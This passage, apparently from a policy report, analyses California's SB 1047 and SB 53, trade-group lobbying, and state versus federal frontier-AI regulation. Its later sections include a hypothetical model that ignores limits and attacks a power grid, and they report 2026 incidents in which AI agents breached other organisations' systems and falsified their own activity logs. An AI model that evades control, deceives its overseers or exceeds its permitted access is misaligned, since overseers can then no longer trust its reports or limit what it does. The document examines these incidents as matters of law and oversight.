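The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet were more conciliatory about SB 53. They opposed the bill unless it was amended, but thanked Wiener for recent improvements and made specific requests. Their letter, reproduced by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, addressed the 5 September 2025 version of the bill.

The groups first objected that the bill placed its heavier duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. They quoted the working group's warning against such thresholds, including its example of DeepSeek. This objection was consistent with their position in 2024, but it fits badly with their concern for start-ups, because applying the rules to every risky model would cover more small companies. The groups could have resolved this by proposing a test of risk that spared harmless start-ups, but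 in their letter they asked for a "risk-based framework" without explaining how to measure the risk.

They also wanted the bill to say that a developer was not responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified, a milder form of Meta's old concern. SB 53 did not require a developer to prevent harm from modified copies, but it did require it to report critical incidents involving "its frontier models". The request was reasonable because it is unclear whether a heavily altered copy of Llama would still count as Meta's model.

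The remaining requests concerned secrecy and enforcement:

- **Internal risk summaries:** The groups thought that sending these to the state every three months was unnecessary and could expose them to spies or criminals. The bill let developers propose another reasonable schedule, and it exempted the summaries from public records requests, but it could not guarantee that nobody would steal them.
- **Whistleblowers:** They argued that existing law was enough. It mostly protects employees who report illegal acts, however, which was the gap that the working group had pointed out.
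- **Incident reports:** They wanted more flexibility because a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. The bill already let developers file an amended report later.
- **Penalties:** They objected to a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The fine was a maximum that depended on the severity of the violation, but the text did not include a period for correction.

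A correction period would have suited some duties better than others. A company that forgot to post a document could fix that in a few weeks without harming anyone. But if a company broke its own safety framework to release a model early, it could profit from the breach within two months, and others could misuse the model in that time. If the groups had limited their request to filing errors, legislators could have granted it with little downside.

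The Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright, as did the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which had signed NetChoice's letter the year before. The September amendments responded to opponents' concerns, so the associations probably helped weaken the bill, though they did not get everything they wanted. Committee staff did not say which group, or which of its members, had asked for each change.

### What membership can show

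In 2025, Tech Policy Press listed Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI among TechNet's members. Google and Meta belonged to CCIA and NetChoice. The table gives each trade group's position on the two bills, using the committee's final list for SB 53. The last column names companies known to be members and is not a full list.

| Group | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Members included |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI |
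| CCIA | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | Google, Meta |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed | Google, Meta |
| NetChoice | Asked for a veto | Not listed | Google, Meta |
| AI Alliance | Favoured a veto | Not listed | Meta |

A company's membership in a trade association is poor evidence of its views on a bill. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53 while TechNet, an association it belonged to, opposed the bill unless amended.

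Meta belonged to two trade associations that signed conflicting letters, so it could not have fully agreed with both letters. TechNet signed the March 2024 letter, which warned of "very real risks posed by small but malicious models", and the Chamber of Progress signed the August letter, which called the harms theoretical. Associations also oppose bills on behalf of businesses with little direct interest in them. The groups registered against SB 1047 in June 2024 included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, neither of which represents companies that train frontier models.

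Membership is still relevant because companies' dues help fund lobbying that they do not have to defend in their own names. A member that strongly disagrees can say so publicly, as Anthropic did in effect by endorsing SB 53. A company that says nothing may agree with its association, disagree mildly, or not care enough to have a view. This uncertainty matters little for SB 1047, which Google and Meta both opposed directly, but it matters more for Google's position on SB 53.

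### Musk's endorsement of SB 1047

Musk announced his support for SB 1047 on X on 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly passed it. He wrote that this was a "tough call" and would upset some people, but that California "should probably pass" the bill. He cited the risk to the public and said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. In *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, Hetzner (2024) described him as a powerful voice joining the debate at a critical moment.

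Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) suggested that Musk might have had motives beyond wanting AI regulated. He had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he founded xAI the same year. Axios added that his AI projects often had fewer safeguards than their rivals. He had also fallen out with Sam Altman and sued OpenAI twice, so he had reasons to welcome a law that OpenAI opposed.

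But the bill would also have applied to xAI. Musk had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis, and Hetzner expected the bill to affect him. A company with few safeguards would have had more work to do than one that already had a safety plan, and a young company would have had less revenue to pay for it. Even if Musk endorsed the bill to hurt OpenAI, it would probably have cost xAI at least as much in proportion to its size.

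Musk's record is also less contradictory than it looks. Someone can believe that every company should slow down and still refuse to slow down alone, because the others would move ahead. Anthropic used similar reasoning about competition when it endorsed SB 53. This explanation makes Musk's support for SB 1047 believable, but it does not excuse weak safeguards at xAI, which he could have improved without waiting for a law.

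It is unclear whether Musk was speaking for xAI. He posted from his personal account, wrote about his own history as an advocate and did not commit the company to anything. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all sent legislators formal letters explaining their reasons, but Musk did not say in his post which duties xAI would accept or how it would carry them out.

xAI had another connection to the bill. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, ran the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm was one of the bill's sponsors, as Fortune (2024) reported. But he was acting for his nonprofit, and an adviser does not set a company's policy. Musk did control xAI, and it would be strange for the company to have campaigned against a bill that its founder supported. His post is therefore good evidence that xAI would not have fought SB 1047 in August 2024. It is much weaker evidence of what the company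 would have done once the law imposed costs on it.

The same distinction applies to Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who attacked the bill on X in July. He recommended an argument by the AI researcher Andrew Ng and wrote that SB 1047 would "essentially kill open source AI", which was much stronger language than Sherman's. Sherman had already written on Meta's behalf, so there was no need to treat LeCun's posts as the company's position.

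### xAI and later state laws

xAI was not on the committee's final list for SB 53, and Musk's support for the earlier bill does not fill that gap. SB 53 was a different bill, and a year had passed. The company did have a direct interest in it. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, estimated that the thresholds captured only three models at the time, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI. Its summary of the law includes a power for the Attorney General to adjust the scope, which legislators had removed, but the 10^26 threshold it used is the one in the final text.

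xAI has openly resisted another Californian disclosure law. In December 2025 it sued the state over AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used for training. The company argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and would violate its right to free speech.

The lawsuit does not show that xAI opposes SB 53. Training data usually has more commercial value than a general account of safety procedures, and SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. The free-speech argument could also apply to SB 53, however, because that law requires companies to publish statements they might prefer not to make. Musk's endorsement is compatible with the lawsuit, since a person can want safety rules for dangerous models and still object to describing their training data to competitors.

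## Should frontier AI be regulated by states or by Congress?

Wiener, Anthropic, OpenAI and the main trade associations all said that federal rules for frontier AI would be better than state ones. They disagreed about what California should do while no federal law regulated frontier models. Wiener and Anthropic thought the state should go ahead with its own rules. OpenAI and the associations argued in 2024 that it should leave the matter to the federal government.

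### The case for waiting

One argument, from Kwon, was that the leading specialists on weapons of mass destruction work for federal agencies. This argument matters more for testing models than for publishing safety plans.

A second argument was that the United States is one market. A developer sells the same model in every state, so a California rule on testing it affects users in Texas, who had no vote on the rule. Thierer told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that states cannot serve as laboratories for policy when one or two large ones effectively set the rules for everyone. At the time, California had almost 50 AI bills pending and New York had more than 130.

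In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) made a legal version of this argument for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states, and courts have inferred that states may not burden that trade excessively. Perault and Ramaswamy concluded that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should police harmful uses within their borders. They added that even if Congress does not act, states do not gain the authority to fill the gap with sweeping laws.

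That last point is correct but proves little. States have a general power to protect their residents, and they keep it when Congress does nothing. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. SB 53 likewise applies the same rules to developers inside and outside California, so a challenge on this ground would probably be difficult.

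The third argument was that conflicting state laws would slow American companies. In his 2025 letter, Lehane added that Chinese companies would probably ignore state laws and benefit from the burden on their competitors, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025). But a company that ignored California's laws might ignore federal ones too, so Lehane's point is a reason to keep any regulation light and has little to do with which government writes it.

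### The case for acting first

Supporters of state action replied that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for Congress. In August 2024 Amodei expected that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that once-hypothetical risks have become documented concerns, citing models that exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. They also argue that California's experience can provide evidence for federal policy. Cuéllar, a co-author, helped lead Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic, so he has a stake in how the law is judged.

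California also has unusual influence. It produces 14.5 percent of US economic output and is home to several of the largest developers, as Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* pointed out. A California law can therefore have much of the effect of a national one. Thierer objected to this. Whether it is a reason for or against state regulation depends largely on whether one expects Congress to act.

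In February 2026 Wiener said in Washington that states should be free to legislate as long as Congress had not acted on AI or any other technology issue, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026). His favourite precedent was California's 2018 data privacy law, because six years after it passed, Congress still had not passed a comprehensive privacy law.

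But other states followed California with privacy laws that differ from one another. A state law can also make a federal law harder to pass, because the state then has its own law to protect. When a federal privacy bill advanced in 2022, Californian leaders objected that it would replace their state's stronger law with a weaker one, and the bill stalled. Nancy Pelosi, a San Francisco Democrat who was then Speaker of the House, was among those who objected, and two years later she opposed SB 1047.

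### The letters from Congress

Opponents of SB 1047 could cite Democrats as well as companies. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024, Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, argued that the bill relied on tests and guidance that did not exist yet, and that it focused on hypothetical harms at the expense of present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections.

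L.A. Area Chamber (2024), a business group, applauded Lofgren two days later and joined the opposition, citing the lack of technical standards. OpenAI quoted her warning that companies might withhold models from California. She had some evidence that a company will sometimes give up a large market, since Meta had just decided not to release its advanced multimodal models in Europe. However, Meta's dispute with European regulators was mainly about training on personal data, which SB 1047 did not restrict.

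Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, wrote to Newsom on 15 August. They said methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Pelosi then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" in a press statement, according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024).

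These interventions gave OpenAI only limited support. Lofgren's first letter to Wiener asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study, not to leave the matter to Congress, and its complaint about immature science would apply equally to a federal bill with the same requirements. She argued that the issue "should be handled at the federal level" after the veto, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024), saying that Congress and the administration were both making progress.

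Before the veto, Gandhi responded to the California members of Congress on Encode's behalf in *Setting the Record Straight*, saying he was surprised that a Congress "mired in gridlock" on AI would try to obstruct a state. After the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* asked the same members to pass at least the whistleblower protections they had praised. This was a fair request, because members of Congress, unlike companies, could introduce the federal law they preferred.

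### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The ban contained no safety duties to replace the state laws it would have blocked, so companies' positions on it were a good test of what they meant when they asked for federal rules. Companies that wanted a national standard had no obvious reason to support the ban, unlike those that mainly wanted fewer rules.

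Anthropic opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times in June 2025 that the ban was too blunt and would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. He proposed that Congress require frontier developers to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks, and said that this federal standard could then override state laws. In July, Anthropic published an outline for a transparency law that a state or Congress could adopt, with duties much like those that SB 53 later imposed.

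OpenAI came closer to asking only for relief from state laws. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government and in return be spared the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. Altman told a Senate committee in May that complying with 50 different sets of rules would be very difficult. Lehane sympathised with the goal of the moratorium but did not formally endorse it. OpenAI did not ask for binding federal rules on frontier safety in any of these statements.

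Google had also asked the White House in March to support federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, as part of a national framework focused on security. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google and Meta, among others, were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Musk attacked the budget bill, but over government spending, so little can be inferred about xAI's view of the AI clause.

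The ten-year ban on state rules would have removed much of the pressure on Congress to pass a national law. Companies ask Congress for national rules partly because they dislike the state ones, and they would have had less reason to ask if they had been free of state rules until 2035. Supporters of the ban could say that it would have given Congress time to write a proper law, but ten years is a very long time in AI.

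The ban's defeat changed the companies' options. State lawmakers of both parties had kept writing frontier-safety bills while it was pending, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted a recent one from Sarah Lightner, a Michigan Republican. PYMNTS linked OpenAI's new interest in California that August to the ban's defeat, after which states offered the quicker route to uniform rules. That seems right, and it suggests that OpenAI cared more consistently about having uniform rules than about which level of government set them.

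### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His December 2025 order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and the threat of reduced broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It also told officials to draft a proposal for a national law that would override state ones. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the order did not itself override any state laws, because that would take further agency action or a court ruling.

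About a week later, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it and called for federal legislation. In 2026 they also stayed out of the technology industry's campaign against the Illinois bill, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Neither company treated the order as a reason for states to stop regulating AI. Their responses are only indirect evidence of what they thought of the order, since a company can approve of New York's law and still hope a court strikes down Colorado's.

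Less is publicly known about what Google, Meta and xAI think of the order. Google had earlier asked Congress to preempt state laws, which fits the order's aim, but that doesn't mean it supports the order's use of lawsuits and funding threats. xAI sued over California's training-data law the same month the order was issued, but the suit doesn't show whether the company wanted the federal government to challenge safety laws.

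Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported that states were increasingly passing the kind of laws Trump had warned against.

### The federal bills of 2026

In 2026 Congress began to consider preemption together with safety duties. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and created federal requirements for frontier models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

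After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to their account, carried by Capitol Releases, which republishes congressional press releases, the bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. It would also override fewer state laws than the draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement also carried by Capitol Releases.

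LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, including Scott Peters, who had signed the House Democrats' letter against SB 1047. In a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Peters praised the bill for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork". He can fairly say that he did what Gandhi accused Congress of failing to do. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. SB 1047's congressional critics had said that whistleblower protection was the part of that bill they liked.

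By September, Senate majority leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarised a Reuters report on the talks, developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though its decision could be challenged in court. The senators had not published the bill's text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

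| Federal measure | Effect on state AI laws | New duties for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Blocks most of them for ten years | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Challenges them through lawsuits and funding | None |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Overrides them for three years | Federal frontier-model requirements |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Overrides fewer than the June draft | Published frameworks, audits and incident reports |
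| Senate negotiations, September 2026 | Would override them | Duty of care; government power to block releases |

OpenAI's position changed most. In September 2026 Lehane asked for mandatory national rules instead of the voluntary cooperation the company had proposed 18 months earlier. He wanted common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports, and shared measures of how far AI systems were speeding up their own development. The rules would apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable models and would not restrict open-weight models as such. He urged Congress to act before it adjourned and expected OpenAI to support any bill that "materially raises the safety bar". He did not say which pending bills met that standard, so the promise does not yet commit OpenAI to supporting a particular bill.

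Anthropic drafted its own federal bill, which it promised to revise in October after safety advocates objected to the leaked text. Writing a bill is stronger evidence of wanting a federal law than praising the idea of one. But it also lets a company choose the rules it would have to follow, so Anthropic's proposal should be judged by its final text, just as OpenAI's should be judged by the bills the company supports.

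Google, Meta and xAI have said less in public about the 2026 bills. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies whose models would be covered by the bill under discussion in the Senate. It did not name Meta or xAI.

### Is there a patchwork?

The companies' practical complaint was that they would have to follow many different state laws. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counted nearly 1,200 state AI bills and 150 enacted laws. These numbers overstate the problem for frontier developers, because most AI bills concern other subjects, and by July 2026 only California, New York and Illinois had passed comprehensive frontier-safety laws. The center thought the three laws looked deliberately coordinated.

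The state laws agree most on the duty to publish a safety framework. California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely follows both. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes an existing voluntary governance framework designed to fit all three states' laws. If one document can satisfy all three states, complying with the second and third states' laws probably adds little cost.

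Incident reporting rules differ more between states. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline with California's 15-day deadline and calls the New York law another unique state standard. Illinois also requires incident reports. Still, a company can meet both the New York and California deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when California's emergency rule applies. It has to fill in more than one form and check more than one definition, but no state forbids what another requires.

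Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reported that New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but the state dropped it after months of negotiation with heavy industry influence. State laws can thus become uniform when the stricter one is weakened, though in this case Illinois then made the laws differ again by going further than the other two states.

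| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing threshold** | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| **Independent audits** | None | None | Annual |
| **Duties a federal standard can satisfy** | Incident reports | Incident reports | Incident reports, frameworks and audits |
| **Start date** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

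The third row weakens the patchwork claim further. In each state, an agency can recognise a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own, and a developer can then choose to follow that standard instead. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that breaking the federal standard would then also violate state law. The states keep their power to enforce, which Lehane's 2025 safe harbour would have taken away. But each state decides which federal standards qualify, so a company could satisfy Illinois with a federal audit and still have to file separate paperwork in California.

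*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the differences between the two states' laws as minor but meaningful and their convergence as overwhelming. Even *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. It finds common ground among the three states in transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

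The patchwork of state rules is therefore mostly a prediction, though it could still come true. New York has a new office that can write its own rules, Massachusetts has considered requiring evaluations every four months, and three attorneys general may interpret the same words differently. In December 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) still described state AI regulation as expanding. Thierer's objection also still applies, because a national company that follows the strictest rule everywhere is letting Illinois decide how Americans in other states are protected. But his objection is about who decides, while the companies mostly complained about cost and confusion.

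### What would settle it

As of early December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. In September, LegiScan listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. For now, California's law applies in full, and the main duties in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect.

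Some of the disagreement is about facts. Companies could publish what it costs them to comply with three state laws and how much of that a single law would save. Those figures will be clearer after January 2028, when Illinois's audits begin. A court ruling on a state frontier law would show how much the Constitution allows states to regulate, and a serious incident would show whether a state agency could do anything useful with a report.

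The harder question is whether a federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed, like the federal minimum wage, or a maximum that they could not. A company that supports state laws only because Congress has done nothing should be content with a strong federal minimum, while one that mainly wants uniform rules will insist on a maximum. Amodei accepted in 2025 that a federal transparency standard could replace state laws. Lehane wrote in 2026 that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place", but did not say whether states could go beyond a federal law.

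## Disclosure or liability: which duties the companies accepted

The California bills contained four main duties for developers: to publish a safety plan, follow it, let outsiders audit it, and bear liability for harm. The companies found the first two much easier to accept than liability.

### Who accepted what

| Duty | Accepted by | Resisted by | Did dropping it change positions? |
|---|---|---|---|
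| **Publish a safety plan** | Anthropic from July 2024; Meta, with reservations, in 2025; OpenAI by July 2026 | OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, as a state requirement | Both bills kept it |
| **Keep to the plan** | The same companies | OpenAI in 2025, through its proposed safe harbour | Both bills kept it |
| **Outside audit** | OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 | Anthropic had doubts in 2024 | Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days later; listed opponents did not move |
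| **Answer for harm** | Anthropic in 2024; Musk, by endorsing SB 1047 | Google and Meta in 2024 | Perhaps Meta's |

Google and xAI are missing from most of the table because neither took a known public position on SB 53.

Legislators removed the audits from SB 53 in September 2025 but kept the duties to publish and comply, so the audits are the best test of whether a concession changed anyone's position. Anthropic endorsed the bill within days, which suggests a link. But Amodei had written a year earlier that audits could work well, so they may not have been the reason the company had withheld its endorsement. The trade associations on the committee's list still opposed the amended bill, either outright or unless Wiener changed it further. If removing the audits persuaded anyone, it was probably Newsom.

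The effect of liability is harder to isolate. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* reports that neither OpenAI nor Meta publicly opposed SB 53, though both had opposed SB 1047. But SB 53 also lacked the earlier bill's shutdown duty and its ban on releasing dangerous models. Liability probably mattered most to Meta, which had complained in 2024 about being held responsible for what others did with its models. OpenAI had objected to regulation by California, which SB 53 also imposed.

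### One catastrophe under both bills

Suppose a large developer spends $500 million on computing power to train a model. Its safety plan promises one round of testing and a review by managers. The tests suggest that the model sometimes ignores limits on its actions, but the managers consider the risk acceptable and release the model. Six months later, while running unsupervised for a customer, the model attacks a regional power grid, killing sixty people and causing $600 million in damage. Either bill would cover an attack this serious.

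SB 1047 as passed would have required the developer to take reasonable care before the release and barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such an attack. An independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance once a year. The Attorney General could have demanded the full safety plan and asked a judge to block the release or order better tests. But he would have needed to learn of the problem in time, and an annual audit might have come too late. His best chance was probably a warning from an employee or contractor, since the bill protected both.

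SB 53 requires the developer to publish its framework and, when it releases the model, a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The Attorney General can seek a fine if he finds out that the developer hid a worrying test result, but the law gives him no power to stop the release, even if the summary discloses such a result. The law protects employees who warn him if their job is to assess such risks, but not contractors who ran the same tests.

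The bills would also treat the developer very differently after the attack. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sought up to $50 million, or 10 percent of the computing cost, if he could show that the developer's carelessness had caused the harm. A court would have considered the quality of the safety plan, and might have found one round of testing weak compared with what rivals did. Under SB 53, he can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only if the developer broke its framework, made false statements or failed to publish or report something. This developer did what it promised in its framework, so it would owe the state no penalty if it also published its results honestly and reported the attack on time.

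The victims' position would have differed less between the two bills. Neither gave them a new right to sue the developer, so they would have relied mainly on ordinary negligence law. SB 1047 would have given them a statutory duty of care to cite and audit reports to use as evidence. SB 53 gives them the framework and the published test results, which could also damage the developer's defense. A company that published a warning and released the model anyway would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

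SB 1047's penalty would also have gone to the state, and $50 million is a twelfth of the damage in this example. SB 1047 therefore offered victims less than the label "liability bill" suggests. Its main advantage over SB 53 was that it would have let the state enforce a standard of care, even before anyone was hurt.

### Existing practice written into law

SB 53 may have passed more easily because it required little that the leading companies were not already doing. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, presented this as a merit. In a July 2025 release, he listed Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had made voluntary safety commitments, and said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field and more accountability. Amodei likewise said that Anthropic already did what the bill required. If so, a company's acceptance of SB 53 is weak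 evidence that it would accept a rule that forced it to change its behaviour.

Legal critics reached a similar conclusion from the law's text. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out that SB 53 does not define an adequate risk assessment, prescribe any tests, or forbid the release of a model that fails the tests its developer chose. A companion Stanford piece, *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), describes the law as providing "disclosure of intentions", in contrast to the demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance called for in the paper's own framework of AI principles.

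But the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned voluntary promises to pause development if they approached certain danger thresholds, KQED reported in July 2026. A company can ignore a purely voluntary promise without saying so. If the promise is in a framework under SB 53, the company must either keep it or publish a weaker framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

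This is a real addition to existing practice, and it matters most for companies that would otherwise promise little or exaggerate. But a false statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Breaches also have to be detected, and *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

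### What the September 2025 amendments cost

The late amendments to SB 53 drew so much criticism because of this weakness in detection. Outsiders learn that a company has broken its framework mainly through audits and whistleblowers, and the amendments removed the audit requirement and narrowed the whistleblower protections. Winshell said lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill, and later wrote that the changes had left only an "illusion of whistleblower protections".

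The criticism of the whistleblower protections is largely right, but calling them an "illusion" goes too far. The law covers only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, not contractors or an engineer in another department who discovers a danger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed several protections that survived, including requirements that large developers give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally and send monthly updates on the investigation to those who use it. The chaptered law also lets a covered employee who successfully sues over a violation recover attorney's fees.

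Removing the audit requirement from SB 53 had no immediate effect, because the July 2025 text would not have required audits until 2030. SB 1047's audits would have started in 2026, but no version of SB 53 would have required them that early, though the bill's critics sometimes write as if it would have. Keeping the requirement would have guaranteed auditors a future market, which might have encouraged them to hire and train staff early.

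Wiener defended the result as the strongest bill he could get signed. He told KQED in July 2026 that he had worked hard with Newsom on a "meaningful and impactful" bill that the governor would accept, and that he did not consider the work finished. After one veto, he had good reason to want a bill that Newsom would sign. But his defence does not explain why each change was necessary, and neither man has said publicly which ones Newsom insisted on. ARI quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

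### The first year in force

SB 53's record so far is thin, partly because the law limits what the public can see. Companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot request them. The office must publish anonymised totals each year, but the first are not due until 1 January 2027, the same day as the Attorney General's first summary of whistleblower reports. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many reports companies have filed, if any.

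Frameworks are easier to check because developers must post them on their websites, and the largest companies had similar documents before the law required them. Whether companies follow them is harder to check. On 10 August 2026, seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly's privacy committee and had steered the bill through it the year before.

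The first open dispute over compliance came in February, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with a model release and OpenAI denied it. Neither side could point to an independent audit to settle the matter. The most serious enforcement effort came after the summer's incidents, when Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Mission Local's September account of the investigation mentions no penalty.

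SB 53 could still matter to that investigation, even though state officials decided that OpenAI was not required to report the breach. The law requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI promised precautions in its framework and did not take them, Bonta could seek a fine, but he might have no case under this law if the framework was vague.

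The state should also have learned something from the regular summaries of internal-use risks described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. These summaries are confidential, so the public does not know whether any contained a warning of what happened. Companies must send summaries only of the assessments they choose to make. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warned in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that such a duty can reward a company for assessing its models less, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for the assessments.

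### Why the July 2026 incidents fell outside the law

OpenAI was internally testing the models that breached Hugging Face in July 2026, and one of them was unreleased. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

The threshold comes from the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require death, injury or a realised catastrophe, and the breach caused none of these. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, that it do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and that the deception show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena found it uncertain whether the breach met each of these conditions.

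The first condition is deception. In July the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing or had just used every means of completing the task. In late August, after Snow had given his view, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. This makes deception much easier to argue.

The law excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to see whether the models would deceive their developer, so the exclusion probably does not apply. KQED, however, wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

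The last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena thought that a breach with limited financial damage was too remote from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model causes such harm by evading its developer's control, and a model that has just evaded control and attacked another company is some evidence of that risk. The state's conclusion is defensible, but the law's text does not require it, and the August findings gave officials a reason to reconsider. The office later told Mission Local only that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, without discussing these conditions.

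Other incidents that summer were even further outside the definition. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A mistake in setting up the test environment had left the models connected to the internet, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). On that account the models did not need to deceive anyone, so the deception category would not apply even if read broadly. Anthropic published the cases voluntarily. Meta also disclosed incidents.

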